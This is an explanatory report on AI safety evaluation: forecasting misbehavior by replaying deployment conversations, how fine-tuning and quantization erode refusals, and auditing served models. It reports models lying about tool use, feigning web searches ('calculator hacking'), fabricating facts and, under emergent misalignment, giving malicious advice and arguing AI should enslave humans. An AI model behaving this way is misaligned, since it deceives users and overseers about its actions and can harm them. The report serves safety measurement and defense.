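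Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Excluding extremism makes the simulation's advantage much smaller, with 9 of 10 predictions correct against 7 of 10 for the challenging prompts. Across all the kinds of misbehavior, including dishonesty, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of large changes 84% of the time.

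Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much worse.

| Misbehavior, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
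| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation underestimated this 21-fold. It also did not predict the increase in emotional reliance, which became two and a half times as common.

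Someone with no simulation at all could simply predict that every rate will stay the same. Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat this prediction. They scored each forecast p against the number K of flagged replies among N:

score = −(K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)) / N

A lower score is better because it means the observed count was less surprising given the forecast. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the simulation about two times in three. The score gives most weight to common misbehavior. The simulation's large gain on lying about tools almost exactly offset its loss on fabricated facts, and its loss on calculator hacking then made its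 average worse.

Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favors a prediction of no change. The simulation's forecasts were off by a smaller factor than that prediction for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 others. This is a reasonable defense of the method, since large changes matter most for a release. But nobody knows before the release which rates will change, so a developer can't tell which of the two groups a forecast belongs to.

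Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. Later they found two errors in the figures for the rival predictions, and correcting them made the simulation look worse. On average it still beat rates estimated from the challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but they don't count this as confirmation because the correction came late. To their credit, they published all three versions.

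### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after the release. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4 → 5.4) for the rate when it continues its own, and r(5.4) for its rate in real use. The error of the forecast is then a product:

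r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket measures the effect of using old conversations, and the second measures the effect of an unrealistic environment. The largest errors came mainly from the environment. If it had been perfectly realistic, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated the simulated replies differently from the real product, and they have since fixed it. Checking whether the fix improves the forecasts that much will require a later release.

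Using more recent conversations may also help. Rates of misbehavior often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the system prompt during the same period, rather than from users. For the pharmacy, replaying last winter's questions to forecast this summer's failures would be a mistake, even with the same model.

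### Simulating tools

Replays become much harder when the model uses tools. If the pharmacy replayed a refund request with the real refund tool connected, it would pay the customer again. If it disconnected the tool, the model would get an error message that the real product would never have produced.

Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used Codex, its coding agent, with GPT-5.4. The newer GPT-5.5 continued the sessions, and the simulator could draw on four kinds of information:

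- the original session, so that a repeated command could get the same result;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, on which it could actually run many commands;
- a database of past tool calls and their responses;
- read-only access to network services.

A version of GPT-5.4 then had to tell a real continuation from a simulated one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation was made without the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it was made with all of that information. Random guessing would give 50%.

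A more capable judge might still tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the simulator, and the researchers had tuned the simulator's instructions against this judge over eight rounds. They also used only sessions with a complete record of the code. Some more direct evidence suggests that the forecasts would be accurate. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex sessions, its rates of misbehavior were close to those in real use, just about within the margin of error.

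OpenAI now uses deployment simulation in its releases. The system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a forecast of misaligned behavior based on replayed internal Codex sessions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the method alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

The pharmacy's tools are simpler. Its simulator could use a copy of the order records from the day of the conversation to answer a refund request, and the search could run on that day's labels. If the pharmacy used today's labels, a dose that was correct last month could count as a failure.

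### Replays by outsiders

Outside researchers can use public conversations in place of OpenAI's, which they don't have. WildChat is a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish the anonymized text. Williams and colleagues had three newer models each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting estimates of how often the models would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

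Outsiders usually can't read a model's full chain of thought either, and some of the graders rely on it. A reply may look honest even when the chain of thought identifies one of its statements as false. Without the chain of thought, the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

An error of that size is small enough to tell whether a problem affects one reply in 1,000 or one in 100,000, but too large to choose between two similar models. WildChat may work better for OpenAI's models than for other companies' models, since its users were talking to ChatGPT.

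### Failures too rare to appear in a replay

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurred once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including one.

For kinds of misbehavior that nobody has thought of, the limit is higher. Williams and colleagues found no new kind in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. Under their assumptions, this rules out only new kinds that occur more than about once in 35,000 replies. The rule of three alone would give a limit of about 1 in 230,000, but an audit may overlook something that appears only once. The researchers therefore assumed that theirs would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for as many as ten new kinds, any of which the audit might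 miss.

There is little evidence on how sensitive the audit is. The only new misbehavior the researchers knew of in the period they studied was calculator hacking, which was fairly common and first appeared with GPT-5.1. When they ran the audit on a simulation of that release afterward, it found the behavior.

To estimate rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, which means testing more of the conversations in which a failure is likely. The tester divides the traffic into groups, measures each group's failure rate, and weights each rate by the group's share of real traffic to correct for the uneven sampling, as in the earlier formula for a mix of hard and easy questions.

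Suppose the pharmacists identify 1% of dosing questions as risky, such as those about two medicines at once. The pharmacy tests 30,000 risky questions and 30,000 ordinary ones, and finds six failures, all in the risky group. The estimated failure rate across all dosing questions is 0.01 × 6/30,000, or 1 in 500,000. A random sample of 60,000 questions would contain only about 600 risky ones and most likely show no failures.

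This estimate depends heavily on how well the pharmacists chose the groups. By the rule of three, the failure rate among the ordinary questions, which make up 99% of the traffic, could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. The pharmacy's estimate has therefore improved without giving it a better guarantee. One failure among the ordinary questions would add about 1 in 30,000 to the estimate, about 16 times as much as the six failures among the risky questions add together.

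Williams and colleagues cite four earlier papers on estimating rare behavior, but they leave stratified sampling to future versions of deployment simulation, so their results don't show how accurate it would be. Testing it would be difficult, because checking a forecast of one failure in 10 million replies requires at least tens of millions of real replies and a grader that almost never makes a mistake. A more practical test would be to hide most of a large data set, use the rest to forecast how often a moderately rare failure occurs, and compare the forecast with the count from the full set.

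Williams and colleagues also warn that even this approach would miss failures that arise from a new ability and aren't triggered by old conversations. If the pharmacy lets its assistant renew prescriptions starting next month, its earlier records will contain no conversations in which the assistant could have renewed the wrong one.

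## How fine-tuning and compression change an evaluated model

Every failure rate so far describes the model that the tester ran, but companies often change a model afterward. Suppose the pharmacy has its provider fine-tune the model on 5,000 replies that its pharmacists wrote. The provider then compresses the model to run it on cheaper hardware. Both steps change the numbers the model computes with, and either can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests without causing it to fail the pharmacy's quality tests.

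### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that a model can lose some of its safety training when a customer fine-tunes it on harmless data (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*).

Choosing a fine-tuned model by its task score can mean choosing the least safe version. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave the base model Llama-2-7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 school math problems. The resulting model solved 24.8% of new problems and complied with 66.0% of harmful requests. Both figures were higher than for any math version the researchers had protected against safety loss. Compliance was 46.4% after fine-tuning on programming tasks instead, and 6.2% after fine-tuning on judging film reviews.

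*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for how training on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals. Safety-trained models refuse some harmless questions because the questions sound dangerous. Training on such questions paired with proper answers pushes the model from refusing toward answering. Training on harmful data pushes it in the same direction, so the change may carry over to requests that the model should refuse.

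The researchers tested this by fine-tuning three models on harmless questions that each model tended to refuse, paired with harmless answers. A moderation filter flagged none of this data. A language model then graded each fine-tuned model's replies to harmful requests on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help).

| Model | Ordinary harmless data | Harmless data the model tended to refuse | Harmful data |
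|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

The damage also depended on whether the model could learn a narrow exception instead of a general habit of answering. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the questions in one training set and 91% in a second. The questions in the first set shared a superficial pattern, and after training on them the model complied with only 5% of harmful requests. After training on the second set, which had no such pattern, it complied with 69%. Each result comes from a single training run, but the difference is very large.

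A pharmacy that wants a less timid assistant would collect this kind of question, such as one from a parent whose child has swallowed tablets. The pharmacy can count how many of its training questions the original model refuses. In the researchers' tests, most of the damage appeared only when such questions made up more than 70% of the data, a share that few companies' records would reach. Ordinary use would give little warning of the damage, since the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B refused 3.5% of everyday requests, up from 3.0% before fine-tuning.

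A low count doesn't guarantee safety, because models rarely refuse math problems. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause in the weights. They compared the original model with a harmful version and called the difference in weights the danger direction. They used a safer version to find a safety direction in the same way. Moving the original weights along the danger direction made the model steadily less safe, and moving them along the safety direction made it steadily safer.

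The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly, a public collection of instructions and answers, and measured the drift after each step t:

drift(t) = (θ_t − θ_0) · V / ‖V‖

The model's weights drifted further from their original values throughout training, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. As drift went from 0 to 6, an automated safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. A developer who tested the model early in training would have seen little reason to stop.

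Ordinary harmless data may have done so little damage in the experiments by Wang, Hu and colleagues partly because they trained on only 1,000 examples, while the other two teams used 5,000 or more. The 1,000-example runs may have ended before the steep fall. Alssum and colleagues also started from a model whose safety training used only 10,000 examples and was probably easier to undo than a commercial model's. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

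### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and it can also cause emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models to write code with security holes without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the models sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions.

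The insecure code alone doesn't explain the effect, because a model did not become broadly misaligned when the users in its training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The misaligned model may therefore have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm its user. Later in 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in three model families, including in a model with only half a billion weights. Some of their training data was bad medical advice.

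The affected models behaved normally much of the time, and the strength of the effect varied between models. The rate of misbehavior on selected questions is also weak evidence of the rate in ordinary traffic. For the effect to appear, the pharmacy's data would need to contain a lot of bad advice, which a pharmacist's review should catch. But if the pharmacy tested its fine-tuned assistant only on medicines, it could miss misbehavior on other subjects.

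### Rounding the weights and the working memory

Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision. Models commonly use 16 bits per weight, whereas a 4-bit format allows only 16 different values within a group of weights. If the weights in a group run from −0.75 to 0.75, the 16 values lie 0.1 apart, and each weight moves to the nearest one. One very large weight widens the range and makes the rounding much coarser for the rest of the group.

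| Original weight | Stored value, range −0.75 to 0.75 | Stored value, range −0.75 to 6.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

With the wider range, the values lie 0.5 apart, so two quite different weights become identical and two nearly equal ones end up far apart. An 8-bit format has 256 values, so no weight would move by more than about 0.015 even with the wider range.

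A provider can also compress the model's working memory, known as the KV cache. For every token it processes, the model stores two lists of numbers in each layer, called keys and values, and uses them to compute later tokens. Each conversation has its own cache, which grows with the conversation's length. Unlike compressing the weights, compressing the cache is a server setting that leaves the model file unchanged. A provider can therefore truthfully say that it serves the evaluated weights even when cache compression has changed the model's behavior.

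### Why quality scores miss the damage

Companies often check a compressed model's quality first and test its safety later, if at all. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 versions, most of them compressed, of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In ten versions, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while the main quality score improved or dropped by no more than about 2 points. The worst was a version of Llama-3.2-1B compressed with GPTQ, a common 4-bit method. Its refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8.

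No single quality threshold would have fixed this. Kadadekar paired each quality measure with each safety measure, and in all 36 pairings the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. Each model had only a few data points, so the individual correlations are weak evidence, but the ten failures don't depend on them. Language models did the grading, and all ten failures remained when a second one regraded a large sample.

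Compressing the cache can have the same effect. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They counted how many harmful requests each model refused with a 16-bit cache but answered with a compressed one. They also measured perplexity, a standard quality score that rises when a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

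| Model | Cache precision | Refusals lost | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4 bits | 15.2% | 1.03 times the original |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 bits | 90.3% | Already 1,803 times the original at 6 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 bits | 1.7% | Clearly worse |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 bits | 91.8% | Clearly worse |

Mistral-7B is the dangerous case because its perplexity hardly changed, so a quality check would have missed its loss of safety. The same check would have shown that Qwen was broken. It would also have flagged Llama, even though Llama's refusals were almost intact.

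Xu and colleagues explain the mismatch by how few of a model's internal features control refusal. Perplexity reflects all of them, so damage to a few barely registers. In their notation:

SNR_refusal = α × SNR_all

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of a signal relative to the rounding error, and α is the average strength of the refusal features relative to all features. An α between 0.001 and 0.01 would explain the observed gap. Outliers, like the large weight in the rounding example, increase the rounding error on weaker signals by forcing coarser steps.

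Compression can also make a model give stereotyped answers. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, gave three models 12,148 questions about people for which the only correct answer was that the text didn't give enough information. They then looked at the questions where the uncompressed model never chose the stereotyped answer in five attempts. With 4-bit weights, the models chose it at least once on 2.2% to 5.6% of these questions, and with 3-bit weights on 6.0% to 21.1%. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B had the highest rate, although its perplexity had risen by only 2.8%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since answers vary between runs even without compression.

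The share of answers that were correctly "unknown" fell from 76% to 63% at 3 bits. The pharmacy's assistant needs a similar ability to detect a wrong label.

### When compression leaves safety intact

Other results are more reassuring. In Kadadekar's tests, GGUF formats with about 5 bits or more changed judged refusal rates by less than 3 percentage points. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) found in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* that models compressed with two 8-bit methods usually stayed close to the originals. With one method, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of compliance with a set of harmful requests fell from 9.7% to 8.7%. They also cite earlier work in which moderate compression made models harder to jailbreak.

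Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found changes in both directions within one model, Qwen3-4B.

| Share of replies | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit with AWQ | Plain 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive when the prompt invited it | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Complied with an unsafe request | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| Followed a harmless instruction | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |

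Each figure comes from 300 samples, and the researchers gave no error margins. By a standard calculation, chance alone could produce differences of about 8 points in the deception row and 5 or 6 in the unsafe-request row. Only the 11-point rise in deception is clearly larger than that. The apparent improvement with AWQ, a method that tries to protect the most important weights, could be due to chance, or the model may have become slightly worse at following any instruction, harmful or not.

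Incoherent replies can distort the results too. When the researchers compressed the smaller Qwen3-1.7B to plain 4-bit weights, its measured compliance with unsafe requests rose by 21 points. But 42% of its replies had become highly repetitive, so the grader may have counted incoherent replies as compliance.

Precision explains much of the difference between safe and unsafe compression. Models with 8-bit weights mostly kept their safety behavior, 4-bit results were mixed, and 2 or 3 bits often caused serious damage. But the number of bits alone doesn't predict the outcome. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one of the two 8-bit cache formats in vLLM, a common program for serving models, and 7.1% with the other. The model also matters, because Qwen's refusals collapsed at a cache precision that left Gemma's almost unchanged. Larger size can help, though only within limits. Mistral's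 24-billion-parameter model withstood a 4-bit cache that damaged its 7-billion-parameter model, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen still lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits.

Safety results can also depend on the language of the test. After Al Hakim and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ, its share of safe replies fell from 83.3% to 78.7% in English, but from 31.9% to 15.3% in Arabic. A pharmacy with Arabic-speaking customers would learn little from the English result.

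### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest protection during fine-tuning is to mix in safety examples. The version that Alssum and colleagues recommend, dark experience replay, also stores the scores that the original model gave to each possible token on those examples. Training then minimizes:

task loss + λ × average of ‖z_new − z_old‖²

Here z_old and z_new are the old and new token scores, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes a difference between them. Adding 250 safety examples to 5,000 math problems lowered the model's compliance with harmful requests from 66.0% to 0.5%, and the share of math problems it solved from 24.8% to 22%.

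The method can make a model overcautious. In a harder experiment, where a tenth of the customer's data was harmful, the protected model refused 14.4% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous. The unprotected model refused 1.3% but also complied with most harmful requests. The pharmacy's question about the child who swallowed tablets is one such harmless question, and the pharmacy may have wanted to fine-tune the model to answer questions like it.

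A company could also screen its training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues calculate how a single example would change the weights and compare that change with their two directions:

risk = Σ [cos(change, danger direction) − cos(change, safety direction)]

The cosine is 1 when the change points exactly along a direction and 0 when the two are perpendicular. The sum covers the weight matrices that training adjusts. The researchers report that the scores remain useful across different models and sizes. Screening requires access to the weights, so the provider would have to do it for the pharmacy.

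When compressing a model, a developer can keep the weights that matter most for safety at 16 bits. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B in *Q-resafe* (2025), using random sampling at temperature 0.95. The original model complied with 29.8% of harmful requests, an ordinary 4-bit version with 37.1%, and the protected version with 30.6%.

Al Hakim and colleagues protected 60% of the weights in their main tests. This gives an average of 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, which saves 30% of the memory, compared with 75% for full 4-bit compression. Their protected Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies to 89.1% of harmful Arabic prompts, compared with 31.9% for the original. This improvement means the method changed the behavior it was meant to preserve, so the developer would need to check whether the model now also refuses harmless questions.

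Different models need different repairs to the cache. Xu and colleagues kept the cache for the first two layers of Qwen-2.5-7B at 16 bits, which cut the model's lost refusals from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. Giving each group of 64 numbers its own rounding range hardly helped Qwen, but it cut Gemma's lost refusals at 2 bits from about 92% to 2.7%. The same method was the best available for Mistral-7B, but the model still lost 7.3% of its refusals. A diagnostic test with a few dozen prompts was usually enough to choose the right repair.

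Developers can also repair a model after compressing it. Chen and colleagues collected answers from the original and compressed models, then trained the compressed model to prefer the original's answers. They tested this on a version of Llama-2-7B whose compression had included some fine-tuning, and its compliance with harmful requests fell from 42.3% to 2.4%. The repair took a little over an hour on one graphics processor. Because the repair involves more training, it produces another model that nobody has evaluated.

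### Which changes void an earlier result

Only repeating the safety evaluation shows whether the other remedies worked. The studies above support a strict rule about when to repeat it.

| Change after the evaluation | What happens to the earlier result |
|---|---|
| Any fine-tuning, including on harmless data or to repair safety | Void |
| A new precision or compression method for the weights | Void, although 8-bit weights are less likely to cause trouble |
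| A new precision or format for the KV cache | Void, even if the weights are identical |
| A different choice of weights or layers to protect | Void |

A void result means only that the old test no longer measures the changed model's failure rate, not that the model is unsafe. If the pharmacy tests the fine-tuned model and the provider then compresses it, the test came too early to measure the compressed model's failure rate.

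A short retest can detect a large drop in refusals. If compression removes 15% of a model's refusals, as it did for Mistral-7B, the chance that the compressed model would still refuse all of 100 harmful requests the original refused is less than one in a million. But a short retest can't re-establish an earlier bound on rare failures. By the rule of three, if the pharmacy replaces 300,000 tests of the original model without an overdose with 3,000 such tests of the compressed one, its upper bound on overdoses rises from about one a month to about 100.

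## Checking that the served model is the evaluated model

A company can repeat its tests after a change only if it knows about the change. The pharmacy chose to fine-tune and compress its model, but a provider can also alter a model, its filters or its settings without announcing it. The pharmacy sees only the model name it sends with each request and the text that comes back. To rely on a published evaluation, it needs a chain of custody, which is a checkable link from that evaluation to the model that answers its customers.

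### What a model name refers to

Some model names identify a snapshot, one fixed version of a model. Others are aliases, which the provider can later point to a different snapshot. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the alias gpt-5.6 points to gpt-5.6-sol. Another alias, chat-latest, points to the newest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI changed its target in June and August 2026. OpenAI recommends a different model for finished products.

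A model's name alone doesn't show whether it is an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, even though the two names have the same format.

A model's behavior can change even when its snapshot is fixed. Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind an identifier, but it may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which occasionally causes minor differences. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing its serving software, without changing the weights. Customers couldn't tell from the announcement whether the speedup involved anything like cache compression, which can weaken refusals.

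Many companies get their models from a host, a business that runs other developers' models on its own servers. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* several ways a hosted model can differ from the developer's own version. Microsoft's Azure turns on a content filter that OpenAI's own service doesn't apply. Together AI discloses that it serves the open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses for the same model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock scheduled it to stay available for another 143 days.

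A router adds another layer because it passes each request to one of several hosts. The forum post *the name is not the model* (June 2026) sent 100 harmful requests to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro preview, both through Google's own service and, at the same time, through OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests. Both routes used the same system prompt, which told the model to be as helpful as possible. Eleven language models graded the replies, and by their median rating 57% of those from OpenRouter were harmful, compared with 12% of those from Google.

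Two routes within OpenRouter reported the same dated version of the model, but one complied with about 27% of the requests and the other with a few percent. Compliance on OpenRouter also changed over time, falling from 57% to 19% in twelve days under a single dated version name.

The tests covered one model and 100 requests, with one reply to each in most of the tests. Between two runs, 36 of the 100 decisions flipped, although the total was 57 both times. Almost the whole gap between the routes came from moderately harmful requests, such as those about fraud and hacking, while both routes refused nearly all of the most dangerous ones. A different system prompt or policy layer could explain that pattern, so the results don't show that the weights differed. Whatever the cause, someone who had tested only the safer route would have badly misjudged the other.

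### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers that sell access to their own models and seven hosts. They scored the developers on 29 questions about version names, records of changes, retirement policies, safety evaluations and support for outside monitoring. They counted only what an outsider can see in public documents, terms of service and ordinary use of the API. One author scored the developers and linked every score to a quoted passage, and the other checked whether the evidence supported the scores. Whenever every developer scored zero on a question, they searched for counterexamples.

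The developers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The scores on individual items are more informative than the totals.

| What the developer makes public | Developers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Instructions for fixing requests to one snapshot | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
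| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to check that the API serves the evaluated model | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 |

None of the nine lets a customer fully trace the published safety results to the model being served. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives detailed safety scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Customers can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't connect that name to either set of scores. Anthropic comes closest. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 says the company evaluated the final released snapshot, although some dangerous-capability results are the highest score from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Customers still have to trust that the API runs the snapshot it names.

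The gap is even wider for chatbots. None of the seven developers that offer both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses, so a regulator who tests the chatbot learns little about the model a pharmacy would use through the API.

These scores measure only what developers disclose, so a developer with a low score may still keep careful internal records and test every model change before making it. The survey shows that better disclosure is practical, because a few companies already provide parts of it. For example, the hosting company Replicate identifies each model version by a hash, a short code computed from the version's files. If the contents of any file change, the hash changes too. An evaluator can record the hash and later request that version, but customers still rely on Replicate to run the files that match it.

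Outsiders who want to check the served model may face legal obstacles. Six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere, which scored near the top for transparency, explicitly prohibits it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI instead forbid using their services to build competing products. A pharmacy that tests its own assistant probably wouldn't violate such a clause, but a rival AI company might. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause in July 2025, and news reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

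A study from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, reviewed the documentation of seven developers and six hosts and also found no complete chain of custody. It adds four small experiments on live services:

- whether a model steers a user away from harm without an outright refusal;
- whether DeepSeek V3 behaves differently at different endpoints, the addresses where companies serve it;
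- whether one deployment behaves differently in different languages;
- whether answers to fixed questions change over 30 days when random sampling is off.

The differences in behavior in these experiments are not equally good evidence that the served model differs from the evaluated one. Differences between languages are weaker evidence because a single unchanged model can be less safe in Arabic than in English, as the compression studies found. Differences between endpoints or over time are stronger evidence because they suggest that something in the served system differs. Outsiders cannot work out what differs without a public link to an evaluated version.

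### Comparing replies with a reference model

A provider has financial reasons to serve something cheaper than it advertises, such as a smaller model at busy times or a compressed version. Asking the model what it is won't reliably reveal the substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models' answers identified at most their family and developer, and that a one-line system prompt could usually make those answers false. Quality benchmarks don't help much either, because a compressed model scores almost the same as the original.

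Statistical tests compare the API's replies with those of a reference model, a copy that the tester runs from published weights. A test's false-alarm rate is the chance that it flags an honest provider, and its power is the chance that it flags a dishonest one.

One common test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar replies are within each source and across the two sources:

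MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are replies from the reference model P, y and y′ are replies from the API's model Q, and E is an average. The function k measures similarity, for example by counting the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose two reference replies match in 12 positions on average, two API replies also match in 12, and a reference reply and an API reply match in 9. The result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. It would be close to zero if P and Q were the same model. To judge whether 6 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the labels "reference" and "API" among the replies many times and counts how often the shuffled data gives a value at least as large.

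The test loses its power when a provider substitutes another model for only some of the replies. Cai and colleagues found that the power fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, when 20% of the replies came from an 8-bit version of the model.

The rank-based uniformity test needs only one API reply per prompt, so a tester can use ordinary prompts that a provider would find hard to recognize as an audit. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, generate 100 reference replies to each prompt. They give every reply a score based on how far down the reference model's list of likely tokens its words appear. The API's reply then gets a rank r between 0 and 1, the share of reference replies with a lower score, with ties broken at random. If the models are identical, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the API's model tends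 to choose words that the reference finds unlikely, they bunch near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest of the n ranks, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is the value it would have if the ranks were evenly spaced.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over every substitution rate from 0 to 100%. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 against hidden prompts that weaken a model's refusals, 0.39 to 0.64 against 4-bit versions of three models, and only about 0.05 against 8-bit versions of two of them. On live services, the test flagged Llama-3.2-3B in at least 96% of trials at two hosts. This is strong evidence that the served models differed from the reference model, but it doesn't identify the cause. A test based on maximum mean discrepancy flagged another host every time because its replies lacked a leading space. Restoring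 the space cut the rate to 21%.

Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. A tester can run the reference model on the same text and compute the difference for each token:

d = log p_API(token) − log p_reference(token)

If the models are the same, d should be near zero. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software-only check, because log-probabilities are very sensitive to changes in the weights. But differences in hardware and serving software also shift log-probabilities slightly, and in March 2025 several providers, including Anthropic, didn't return them. A dishonest provider could also send suspected test prompts to the evaluated model.

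### How honest settings hide a substitution

All these comparisons become harder when the tester doesn't know the provider's settings. An honest provider may change the text without changing the model by choosing its own temperature, excluding unlikely tokens, adding a default system prompt or penalizing repeated words.

Suppose a tester runs the reference model at temperature 0.5 and an honest host uses 1.0. The host's replies contain more unlikely words, so their ranks bunch near 1 and the test flags the host. The tester can raise the threshold until no honest setting triggers the test. But the test may then miss a host that replaces one reply in ten, because this may shift the average less than a change of temperature does.

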